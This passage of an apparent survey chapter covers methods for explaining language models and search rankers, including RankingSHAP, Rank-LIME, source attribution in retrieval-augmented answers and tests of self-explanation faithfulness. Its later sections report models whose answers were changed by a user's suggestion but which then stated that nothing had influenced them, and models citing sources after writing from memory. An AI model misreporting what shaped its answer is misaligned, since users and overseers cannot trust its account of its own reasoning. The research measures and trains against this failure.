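Simple word matching beat every other method in the comparison by a wide margin when the measure was the probability of the original sentence, but it did worse than LIME and ESCI when the measure was whether the new biography implied that sentence. Beating random scores is therefore a low standard when a model mostly rephrases its input. A developer should also check that an attribution method beats word matching, since otherwise there is little reason to do the extra model runs.

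Rezaee and colleagues also found that methods often ranked different facts as most important. When LIME used the model's probabilities, its top-ranked fact was among the top two for leave-one-out 76 per cent of the time. For attention rollout, the figure was 17 per cent.

### Following influence through the answer

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, traces influence back through the earlier parts of an answer. It can start from any attribution method, so researchers can compare the effect of tracing with the effect of the starting method.

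The table shows the results of their deletion tests on school maths problems, in which they removed whole sentences from the prompt. The numbers are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. "Direct" scores don't use tracing.

| Starting method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, traced | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
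| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.218 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Sentence removal, fall in the output's probability | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Sentence removal, shift in all probabilities | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.161 | 0.158 |

Across four models, tracing improved the maths results by an average of 16 per cent. The average gain was 11 per cent on two other tasks, listing facts from a prompt and answering questions that take several steps of reasoning. Walker and Ewetz's headline figure of 40 per cent comes from their measure of evenness, not from these deletion tests.

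The starting method often mattered more than the tracing. On Llama, traced scores from Integrated Gradients were much worse than direct scores from any method that removes or replaces sentences. On Qwen, direct scores from Integrated Gradients were about as good as those from ReAGent. Tracing is therefore a useful addition for long reasoning, but it can't make up for a starting method that works poorly on the model. It also adds nothing if the answer is a single sentence, because there are no earlier sentences to trace through.

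### Repeated and reordered prompts

Real prompts often repeat an instruction or contain several passages that state the same fact. If adding a copy or changing the order doesn't change the model's answer, one might expect the explanation to stay the same too. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues tested this in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (February 2026). They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts, and compared explanations only when the model's output had not changed.

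One method scores each part of the prompt by how much information it gives about the output that the other parts don't. Its developers compared it with attention and with removing parts of the prompt, using GPT-2 and 20 prompts from a question-answering dataset.

| Method | Rank correlation between versions | Overlap of the top five parts | Splitting of credit between copies (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
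| Removal | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Their method | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

By these figures, Sengupta and colleagues' method was the least stable of the three, and it split credit between copies more than attention did. They argue that its rankings change because it is designed to move credit away from repeated parts. But a separate breakdown in the same paper gives the method rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.74 and splitting scores of 0.06 to 0.10, which are hard to reconcile with the first set of figures. The study is weak evidence about which method is the most stable, because it used so few prompts and a small, old model, and its figures conflict.

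It does show why stability is hard to define. Sengupta and colleagues want an explanation to credit one source when another merely repeats it. But they prove that if two parts of a prompt are exact copies, their method in the ideal case gives both a score of zero, because each adds nothing to the other. Leave-one-out has the same problem, as in the review containing both "great" and "loved". Suppose an instruction is worth 1 point and appears twice. Leave-one-out gives each copy 0, so the instruction seems to have no effect. Shapley values give each copy 0.5, which keeps the total at 1 but makes each copy look half as important as the instruction would if it appeared once.

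Both sets of scores are correct about what they measure, but only the Shapley scores still add up to the instruction's full effect. Someone who checks an explanation by duplicating a passage should therefore compare the copies' combined score with the original score. If the combined score drops to nearly zero while the answer stays the same, a low score from that method may mean only that the passage has a duplicate elsewhere in the prompt. Similarly, when two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out can rate both as unimportant in MExGen's first stage, and MExGen then never scores their individual words.

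## Search ranking and answers drawn from retrieved documents

Someone looking at search results can ask why one document scored as it did, why it ranked above another, or why the whole list is in this order. In their survey *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) call the answers pointwise, pairwise and listwise explanations. These explanations can identify completely different words as important.

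Suppose that a search for "chair yoga" returns documents A, B and C with scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0. Masking "yoga" in the query lowers every score by 2. Masking "chair" lowers only A's score, by 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

| Query | A | B | C | A minus B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chair yoga" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | A, B, C |
| Without "yoga" | 3.0 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | A, B, C |
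| Without "chair" | 4.7 | 4.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 | B, A, C |

A leave-one-out explanation of document A's score gives "yoga" 2 points and "chair" 0.3. But "yoga" has no effect on the order, and A ranks above document B only because of "chair". A heat map of A's score would therefore mislead a user who wants to know why A ranked higher.

Real rankings can be just as close. In an example from the survey, the top five results for "can you do yoga from a chair" have scores between 9.29 and 9.37, and the top two differ by only 0.03 points.

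Any method that can explain one number can explain the difference between two documents' scores, as in the contrastive explanations of generated text. But a list of ten documents has 45 pairs, so explaining the whole order requires a way to summarise the comparisons.

### Turning an order into a number

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose some features to hide, and hide them in the same way in every document.
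2. Rank the altered documents again.
3. Measure how similar the new order is to the original one.
4. Use this similarity as the payoff and compute Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features.

For the third step, they mainly use Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

*τ* is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the example, hiding "yoga" leaves *τ* at 1. Hiding "chair" swaps one of the three pairs, so *τ* falls to (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, and hiding both words gives the same value. The Shapley values are therefore 0 for "yoga" and 0.67 for "chair", which add up to the drop in *τ* when both words are hidden.

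What the scores explain depends on the similarity measure. Kendall's tau gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom, although most users look only at the top. Heuss and colleagues suggest counting only pairs that involve the top results, or measuring how far one document moves. Tau also changes only when two documents trade places, so a feature that gives a document most of its lead gets no credit unless hiding it, alone or with other features, changes the order.

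To check RankingSHAP against known answers, Heuss and colleagues wrote a simple program that ranks job candidates. It adds up scores for skills, experience and grades, and multiplies the total by 0.1 if a candidate does not meet the job requirements. In one test case, three candidates all meet the requirements and have totals of 2.37, 2.18 and 1.67. Marking all three as unqualified would cut their scores to about 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17 but leave the order unchanged. RankingSHAP correctly gave the requirements a score near zero, while ordinary SHAP, applied to one candidate at a time, rated them as important.

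The program also penalises graduates of one university. When Heuss and colleagues added a graduate of that university to the candidates, only RankingSHAP gave "university" a higher score than in the ordinary case. An auditor would look for this kind of bias. But explaining how a program with five inputs ranks a handful of candidates is much easier than explaining a neural search engine.

### Rank-LIME and how the two compare

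*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) adapts LIME to ranking. The method changes how often words occur in the query and documents, records the new rankings, and fits a linear model to reproduce them. Fitting requires an error measure that changes smoothly, and Kendall's tau does not, so the method uses smooth approximations of ranking measures. It also groups words that tend to occur together and changes them as a unit, to avoid producing texts unlike the ranker's usual input.

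A test of the method used three rankers, 50 queries and the top ten documents for each query. It ranked each query's documents again using only the eight most important words and their weights, then compared the new order with the original. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the two orders.

| Ranker | Random weights | Best earlier method | Rank-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
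| BERT | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| T5 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.47 means that the explanation puts about 74 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 60 per cent for random weights. Rank-LIME therefore does better than the alternatives but still gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong. The result for BM25 is more worrying because BM25 is a classic formula that scores documents by counting query words, adjusting for rare words and long documents. Eight weighted words reproduce the order of only about 80 per cent of its pairs, so part of the problem must lie in the explanation method rather than in the complexity of neural rankers.

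Heuss and colleagues compared the two methods on two public datasets, MQ2008 and MSLR-10k, which describe each document with 46 or 136 precomputed numbers, called features. They estimated the true importance of every feature and measured how many places off each method's ranking of the features was on average, so a lower score is better.

| Method | MQ2008, top 3 features | MQ2008, top 10 | MSLR-10k, top 3 | MSLR-10k, top 10 |
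|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Rank-LIME, averaged over documents | 1.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| SHAP on single documents, averaged | 2.7 | 5.8 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| LIME on single documents, averaged | 10.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Random scores | 21.1 | 18.6 | 66.9 | 62.9 |

RankingSHAP's large lead comes mostly from how the test was designed, because the "true" importance is itself a Shapley value of Kendall's tau, estimated from many more samples. The result shows that RankingSHAP approximates its own target well, which is useful because exact Shapley values take too long to compute, but not that this target best explains why the ranker produced a given order. Heuss and colleagues also wrote their own version of Rank-LIME for the comparison, and none of their tests used words as features.

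Explaining a whole ranked list is not always more accurate than explaining single documents. On MSLR-10k, Rank-LIME, which explains the whole list, was about as accurate as LIME applied to single documents for the top three features and less accurate for the top ten.

### Why dual encoders need scores for pairs of words

Rankers also differ in when they compare the query with a document. A cross-encoder processes the two together and outputs one relevance score. A dual encoder turns each text into a vector separately, and the score is usually the dot product of the two vectors. The system can compute the document vectors in advance, which makes dual encoders fast enough to search millions of documents.

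If a text's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, the score splits exactly into one term for each pair of words:

score = (Σ*ᵢ* *qᵢ*) · (Σ*ⱼ* *dⱼ*) = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *qᵢ* · *dⱼ*

Here *qᵢ* is the vector of a query word and *dⱼ* the vector of a document word. No term belongs to a single word, because a query word contributes nothing until it meets a document word. Scores for single words must therefore combine these terms, and they lose information in the process. Suppose that two models compare the query "cheap car" with the document "inexpensive automobile":

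| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cheap, inexpensive | 2 | 1 |
| cheap, automobile | 0 | 1 |
| car, inexpensive | 0 | 1 |
| car, automobile | 2 | 1 |
| Total score | 4 | 4 |

The first model matches the synonyms. The second treats every pair of words as equally similar and would probably return many irrelevant results. Yet removing any one of the four words lowers the score by 2 in both models, so leave-one-out produces the same heat map for each. The interaction formula given earlier for sentence pairs recovers the numbers in the table exactly.

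Each word's vector also contains information from the rest of its text, so a high score for "cheap" and "inexpensive" may partly reflect the words around them. Sun uses tables of pair scores to meet the same need in fact-checking, but the argument for them is stronger with dual encoders because the two texts are combined only in the final product.

*Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) nevertheless scored single words. The method applies Integrated Gradients twice, first blanking out the query while keeping the document, then the reverse. In the "cheap car" example, if the blank contributes nothing, the query words would share 4 points and the document words would share the same 4 points again. Both halves of the heat map explain the same score, so a reader should not add them up.

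Yüksel compared a dual encoder before and after training it for searches on finance and on COVID-19. Retrieval improved on both, and in the finance example the trained model gave more weight to "hedge" and "gold". On COVID-19 papers, the titles' total score went from clearly negative to positive, probably because the additional training had placed the title at the start of each document. The changes are plausible, but the evidence for individual words comes from inspecting a few examples. To explain a ranking, Yüksel also added up each word's scores over the top 25 documents. These totals show what the documents' scores have in common, but not why one document ranked above another. In the first example, "yoga" would again have the highest total.

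### How little testing there was

By 2022, researchers had applied most of the standard attribution methods to search, but they had rarely checked the results. In their survey, Anand and colleagues list four lines of work that used LIME, a version of SHAP, and attention to score how much each word mattered to a text ranker. They classify the evaluations as anecdotes, visualisations or comparisons with a reference, and none as a test of faithfulness. The version of SHAP was compared with LIME, whose faithfulness was uncertain. They advise caution about any conclusion from such explanations unless someone has tested the method rigorously.

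Caution is sensible. In one experiment in the survey, Qiao and colleagues found that a BERT ranker gave common words such as "the" about as much attention as other words, but removing the common words hardly affected the ranking. The ranker's scores depended on only a few words in each document, often words that also appeared in the query.

Testing has improved since then, mainly because researchers have begun to build cases with known answers, like the job-candidate program. Rankings still lack the common benchmarks that classifiers have. Yüksel judged examples by eye, citing the lack of a standard quantitative test.

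### Inside three cross-encoders

Another way to check an explanation is to intervene inside the ranker. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) studied three cross-encoders: MiniLM, with 33 million parameters, and two versions of MonoBERT, the larger with 340 million. All three were trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches. The researchers tested them on similar searches and on six datasets outside their training data, including medical, financial and news searches.

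They used a form of Integrated Gradients to score attention heads and other internal parts, then blocked the flow of information between parts of the input to see what stopped working. In all three models, information passes between the query and the document in the early and middle layers. Some heads match identical words, and later ones match words with related meanings. The results then collect at the positions of the query words and reach a special summary token only near the end. The model computes its score from that token.

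Heat maps of attention can miss the text that determined a document's score. In MiniLM, the summary token attends mostly to the query in the last few layers, so a map of those weights would highlight the query even if a phrase in the document had determined the score several layers earlier.

The gradient scores agreed fairly well with independent evidence. Lu and colleagues had earlier identified MiniLM's matching heads by intervening on them directly, and eight of the ten heads with the highest gradient scores in the new study were among those. This supports using gradients to find important parts of this model, though it doesn't show that gradient scores for words are faithful.

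How well an explanation carried over to a new subject depended on the model. In MiniLM, mostly the same internal parts were important on all the unfamiliar datasets, but in both MonoBERT models, almost no part was among the most important on every one. The general flow of information stayed much the same, but the parts of MonoBERT that matter most for financial searches may not be those that matter most for medical searches.

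The most surprising finding is that MiniLM appears to look for signs that a document is *not* relevant. Several results point this way:

- Some of its heads exchange more information between query and document when the document is irrelevant.
- When the researchers blocked everything except the summary token's attention to itself, and gradually increased that attention, the predicted probability of relevance rose with it (a correlation of 0.92). The larger MonoBERT showed almost no such relationship (0.14).
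- A version of MiniLM trained on more difficult irrelevant documents predicted "relevant" by default when it received no information from the text.

MiniLM may therefore score a document as relevant unless it detects a mismatch. This would make high scores hard to attribute to particular words, because a score might depend on the absence of a mismatch, which no word in the text represents. The evidence is preliminary. The second experiment used a single query and document, and blocking nearly all attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. In a related test, MiniLM kept about 80 per cent of its performance even though the blocks were meant to stop the summary token from receiving anything from the other tokens. Vast and colleagues take this as a sign that information was leaking through.

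### Which document did the answer come from?

Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search for documents and pass the best ones to a language model that writes the answer. Even a perfect explanation of the ranking does not show which documents the model used to write the answer. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (Elganayni and Saleh, 2026) cites two findings on this. Randl and colleagues found that language models completely ignored the top-ranked document for 47 to 67 per cent of queries. Wallat and colleagues found that models added up to 57 per cent of citations afterwards, to support something they had written from memory.

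Highlights could in principle reveal this. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested whether they do, using questions where the source of the answer is known. For example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport. The researchers give it a document that says Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the document, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. They tested four situations:

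- one document that contradicts the model's memory;
- one irrelevant document that contains a different possible answer;
- two documents that contradict both the model's memory and each other;
- one irrelevant document and one that contradicts the model's memory.

They compared leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, the attention weights of one selected head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight searches all layers for the head that most raises the logit of the model's answer above that of the rival answer, such as "Ankara" above "Newport". It then shows where that head attends.

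The tests used four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first two columns of the table show how far the five highest scores in each document reduce uncertainty about the source. Perfect highlights would reduce it by 100 per cent. The last two columns show how highly each method ranked the answer word when the model had taken it from a document. A method scores 1 if it always ranks the word first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

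| Method | Document or memory? | Which of two documents? | Rank of answer word, one document | Rank of answer word, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Leave-one-out | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.18 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | about 9% | – | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | – | 0.15 | 0.16 |

MechLight performed best overall, but its highlights left at least three quarters of the uncertainty about an answer's source unresolved. When the document contradicted what the model had learned, leave-one-out was slightly better at identifying whether the answer came from the document or the model's memory, but its results varied widely between models and datasets.

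Integrated Gradients was much better at finding the answer word than at showing whether the model had used the document or its memory. It ranked the document's words about equally high in both cases. With this method, highlighted document words are therefore poor evidence that the answer came from the document, though a user who saw "Ankara" highlighted could easily take the highlight as proof.

These cases are easy in one respect: the possible answers always differ, so anyone could identify the source perfectly by searching the documents for the answer. A method that fails here has little to offer, and even success doesn't show that it can do more than a text search. Cases where a document agrees with what the model already knows are harder and more common, but Sun and colleagues excluded them because nobody knows which source is correct.

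When there were two long documents, every method assigned more importance to one position. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients gave more weight to the second document, which was closer to the question, while attention and MechLight gave more to the first. The pattern remained when the researchers swapped the documents. Because the methods differed on the same models and texts, the models' own sensitivity to position cannot fully explain the pattern. As with classifiers, reordering the text is a useful check for position bias.

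All the methods got worse as documents got longer. Sun and colleagues looked at 50 failures from each dataset. In each, the model had copied the answer from the document, but none of the top five words was the answer. In short documents, the highlights often fell on punctuation or words such as "The". In longer ones, they often fell on names near the answer. Some highlights were on the question, which doesn't show a user where the answer came from.

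Sun and colleagues draw mixed conclusions about whether methods that do well on ordinary faithfulness tests are also better at identifying the source. They call the poor results of Integrated Gradients and attention surprising because both did well on such tests, but elsewhere they suggest that more faithful methods did identify the source better. The study covers only short answers, and the scores explain only an answer's first token. A paragraph-long answer that combines several documents would be harder to explain and test.

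### Training a search system on attribution scores

Attribution scores can be useful even if nobody reads them. Elganayni and Saleh used them to train a re-ranker, a model that reorders search results before the generator receives them. For each of 1,116 questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a dual encoder retrieved ten passages and a language model wrote an answer. Elganayni and Saleh then used C-LIME, one of the scoring methods in MExGen, to measure how much each passage had influenced the answer.

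Next, they trained a small cross-encoder to predict these scores from the question and passage alone. For new questions, it reordered the dual encoder's top 50 passages and passed the best ten to the generator. This takes about 80 milliseconds, because the slow attribution runs are needed only for training.

The table shows two measures of the answers' citations, in per cent. "Support" is the share of cited sentences that the cited passages back up. Elganayni and Saleh call this citation faithfulness, but it does not measure whether the passages caused the model to write those sentences. "Expert match" measures how well the answers' citations cover the content of the citations legal experts chose.

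| Re-ranker | Mistral 7B, support | Mistral 7B, expert match | Llama 3 8B, support | Llama 3 8B, expert match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 54.7 | 72.8 | 50.3 |
| Cross-encoder without attribution training | 76.4 | 57.4 | 74.3 | 52.2 |
| Trained on the other model's scores | 76.9 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 53.1 |
| Trained on the same model's scores | 79.8 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 56.0 |

Training on a model's own attribution scores clearly helped, so the scores must contain some useful information about the passages. It is less certain how much, because the untrained cross-encoder had never seen questions about human rights law, and training it on another signal from the same questions might also have helped. The generators also rarely cited the exact paragraphs that experts chose. Results on that measure rose only from 8.9 to 9.4 for Mistral and from 9.9 to 10.3 for Llama.

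A re-ranker trained on the other model's scores kept 43 to 51 per cent of the gains, which Elganayni and Saleh emphasise as evidence that the benefit partly transfers between models. Most of what it kept, however, comes from using any cross-encoder. It scored at most 0.9 points higher than the cross-encoder with no attribution training, and was slightly worse on support for Llama.

They also found that the two trained re-rankers agreed with each other much more closely (a correlation of 0.86) than the attribution scores they had learned from did (0.48). In their view, training removed noise specific to each model and left a shared signal. This is possible, but both re-rankers started from the same pretrained network and saw the same questions, which would also make them similar.

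One of their examples shows both the benefit and the risk. The question was how to decide which electronic data the prosecution must disclose in a criminal case. Eight of the dual encoder's top ten passages were about press freedom, apparently because they contained words such as "criteria" and "disclosure". The re-ranker moved the most relevant passage from eighth place to first. It also moved a passage from 23rd place to second that was about search engines refusing to remove links, and the new answer cited it. Attribution scores measure what influences the generator, so if irrelevant passages influence its answers, the re-ranker learns to rank such passages higher.

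## Asking the model which words it relied on

Users of closed models can't apply methods that need gradients or attention weights. The method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues can work from text alone, but it needs many runs of the model when the input is long. Asking the model to explain its own answer takes only one more message.

These self-explanations are usually fluent, and many chatbots offer them without being asked. The same model weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so in principle the explanation could draw on whatever produced the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. The training text also contained a huge number of human explanations, so the model can easily produce what a person would have said about the same input.

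### Checking an explanation with a second question

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, studied only the three forms of explanation that predict something about the model's behaviour.

| Form | What the model writes | The explanation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The words without which nobody could determine the label | The model can't classify the text after software blacks out those words |
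| Redaction | A copy of the text with those words already blacked out | The model can't classify the copy |
| Edit (a "counterfactual") | A copy with as few changes as possible that should reverse the answer | The model reverses its answer |

In one example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job whose CV lists a degree in biology. When the researchers ask for a change of five words or fewer that would make the answer "yes", the model changes the degree to computer science. They then submit the new CV in a separate session, since in the original one the model might say "yes" only because they had just asked for that answer. The model again answers "yes", so the explanation passes. The checks for word lists and redactions are deletion tests in which the model itself picks the words. For these, the prompt warns that words may be missing and allows the answer "unknown".

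An explanation can pass this test and still leave out something important. Suppose the model also marks candidates down for belonging to a women's chess club, a bias that Amazon found in a hiring system in 2018. Changing the degree might still reverse the decision, so the explanation could pass without revealing the penalty for club membership.

Edits can also be too broad to explain much. In one example, Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 to turn a hostile review of a film about Ned Kelly into a positive one with as few edits as possible. The model rewrote almost the whole review, then labelled the new text positive. The edit therefore counted as faithful, although it reveals little about which words had made the original negative.

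### No form worked everywhere

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023: two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, and one Mistral model. They used 25,000 film reviews, 1,000 bAbI puzzles, 600 questions about stories and 277 sentence pairs, and counted only the texts that a model had labelled correctly.

On the film reviews, edits were the most faithful form of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon. The best form also changed with the task. The larger Llama 2's edits were reliable only for film reviews, and its word lists only for the sentence pairs and the puzzles. Rewording the prompts made little difference to this model, so its failures were not due to one unlucky phrasing. But Madsen and colleagues point out that a failed check can't prove that a model is unable to explain itself.

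They concluded that people cannot generally trust self-explanations, and saw no grounds for trusting free-form reasons more, because the three checks do not apply to them. In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues have since proposed testing free-form reasons by contradicting what the explanation claims and checking whether the prediction shifts.

### Larger models write better edits

Those five models are now several generations old. In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues repeated the editing check in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, using film reviews and natural language inference. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that reversed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, an estimated difference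 of 72 points between 1 and 64 billion parameters. The bigger models also made a larger share of their changes to words that people had marked as evidence.

I don't think this shows that larger models know more about themselves, because they are also better writers and classifiers. Anyone who can turn a bad review into a good one will reverse the label given by any competent classifier, without knowing how the classifier works. Comparing a model's edits with another model's would help to separate writing skill from self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues treat the edits as useful evidence about behaviour, not as direct access to a model's reasoning.

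Asking the model to name the key evidence first and then edit it made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked. But these edits reversed the answer less often. The extra step therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

### Teaching a model to imitate leave-one-out

Attribution scores can be used to create training data for written explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each text, then built an example explanation from it in each of the three forms. For "I hate waking up early", the word list is "hate", the redaction blacks out "hate", and the edit replaces it with "love". They trained two Tulu 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 of these explanations at a time,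 mixed with 10,000 examples from the models' original training to preserve their other skills.

The table shows the share of one-word explanations that passed the check before and after training, for the larger model.

| Task | Word list | Redaction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Natural language inference | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
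| Topic of news headlines | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, training with explanations raised 15 of the 18 scores. Training on the correct labels alone did little to improve faithfulness and often reduced it.

The scores look low partly because many predictions stay the same when any single word is removed. On a sample of tweets, even the words chosen by leave-one-out passed only 34 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. After training, the models' own word lists came fairly close, at 30 and 26 per cent. This is useful because asking the model takes one message, while leave-one-out needs a separate run for every word. But the models probably also learn the method's weaknesses, such as giving each redundant word a score of zero.

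Word lists carried over best to new conditions. When the larger model could name as many words as it liked, its score on tweets rose from 23.4 to 43.5 per cent after training on single words. Training on tweets also raised its scores by 7 points on inference and 4 on news, two tasks it had not practised explaining. Redactions and edits mostly did not improve on unpractised tasks. But a model trained on one form of explanation often got better at the other two on the same task, which suggests that it learned more than a format.

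Training the model this way requires access to the model and its original training data, so the method is for developers. All three tasks also have short inputs and a fixed set of labels.

### Did the user's suggestion change the answer?

For an open question, a user may care less about which words the model relied on than about whether the answer is the model's own. Suppose the user writes, "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and the model answers X. The user has a second opinion only if the model would have answered X without seeing the user's guess.

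In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". To test whether an answer suggested in the prompt had influenced the model, they asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model had not adopted it, or gave the same answer in at least three reruns. They left out the cases in between.

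A model makes an omission when it fails to name a suggestion that changed its answer, and a false attribution when it names one that made no difference. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always writes "none" scores 0.50. The table covers 1,708 questions. CREDIT is Zhou and colleagues' training method.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
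|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, with CREDIT | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 44% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, with CREDIT | 26% | 12% | 0.81 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the eleven leading models in the study. Suggestions rarely swayed these models (Claude Opus 5.5 was swayed in only 126 cases), but when one did, most of them seldom disclosed it.

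CREDIT takes a model's own answers, replaces only the last line with the correct statement, and trains the model on the result. On a smaller test of 105 trivia questions, it cut Qwen3-8B's omission rate from 100 to 14 per cent, while false attributions rose from 1 to 14 per cent. The larger set was harder, perhaps because nearly half its questions are about common misconceptions, a type of question the training did not include.

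Part of this improvement requires no knowledge of the model. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion led them to it. Cases where the answer and the suggestion agree are harder. On these, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.52 to 0.74 on the larger set, so the model had learned something that the user could not see just by comparing the answer with the suggestion.

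Two other experiments show how narrow such learning can be. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see. Training it only on users' suggestions lowered its score for reporting the influence of search results and other tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. CREDIT therefore trained on four kinds of information. This improved reporting of some kinds left out of training, such as a claim to be a professor (0.68 to 0.79), but barely helped with notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63).

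Users of a closed model can run the test themselves by asking the question several times in new sessions, without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues recommend such reruns alongside the model's statement when the stakes are high. Even a correct "none" means only that the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion. The suggestion may still have made that answer more likely.

### Can the tests recognise a faithful explanation?

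All these results depend on the tests used. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a benchmark called Causal Diagnosticity to evaluate such tests. They make two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they change Rihanna's profession to researcher in one version and lawyer in the other, so both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version but not the second.

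For the first version, a good test should therefore give "researcher" a higher score than "lawyer". Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a test gets right, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The table summarises results for four tasks and two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All the tests except simulatability apply here to reasoning that comes before the answer.

| Test | What it does | Average | Range |
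|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots; confidence should fall | 0.73 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Early answering | Keeps only the first third; confidence should fall | 0.65 | 0.44–0.86 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that matter for the answer and for the explanation | 0.55 | 0.32–0.94 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts errors; confidence should fall | 0.54 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer | 0.50 | 0.50–0.51 |
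| Paraphrasing | Rewords the explanation; confidence should hold | 0.48 | 0.39–0.56 |

Only the filler-token test beat chance on every task with both models, and it still got about one pair in four wrong. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the poor scores. On the analogy task, a separate check suggested that fewer than half of the altered facts had taken effect, and CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from that task.

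Tests that measured how far the model's confidence fell usually did better than tests that recorded only whether the answer changed. For Qwen on fact-checking, the yes-or-no version of the filler-token test scored 0.50, compared with 0.83 for the version that used confidence. Users of closed models that return only text can run only the yes-or-no version. The checks for word lists, redactions and edits are also yes-or-no tests, but the benchmark did not measure how well they separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

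Dots and half-finished sentences are also unfamiliar inputs, so they raise the same objection as blanked-out words. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) avoids them by using activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another, to check whether the answer and the explanation have the same causes. Users of closed models cannot apply this method because they have no access to the model's internals.

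Researchers also disagree about what should count as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning which leaves out an influential hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to compress a great deal of computation. In some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for omitting a hint passed other tests. This is a reasonable defence of a summary that skips a step, though those passes are only as reliable as the tests. It doesn't excuse a model that writes "none" after a suggestion has changed its answer, because that statement is false.

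## Whether some tasks resist explanation

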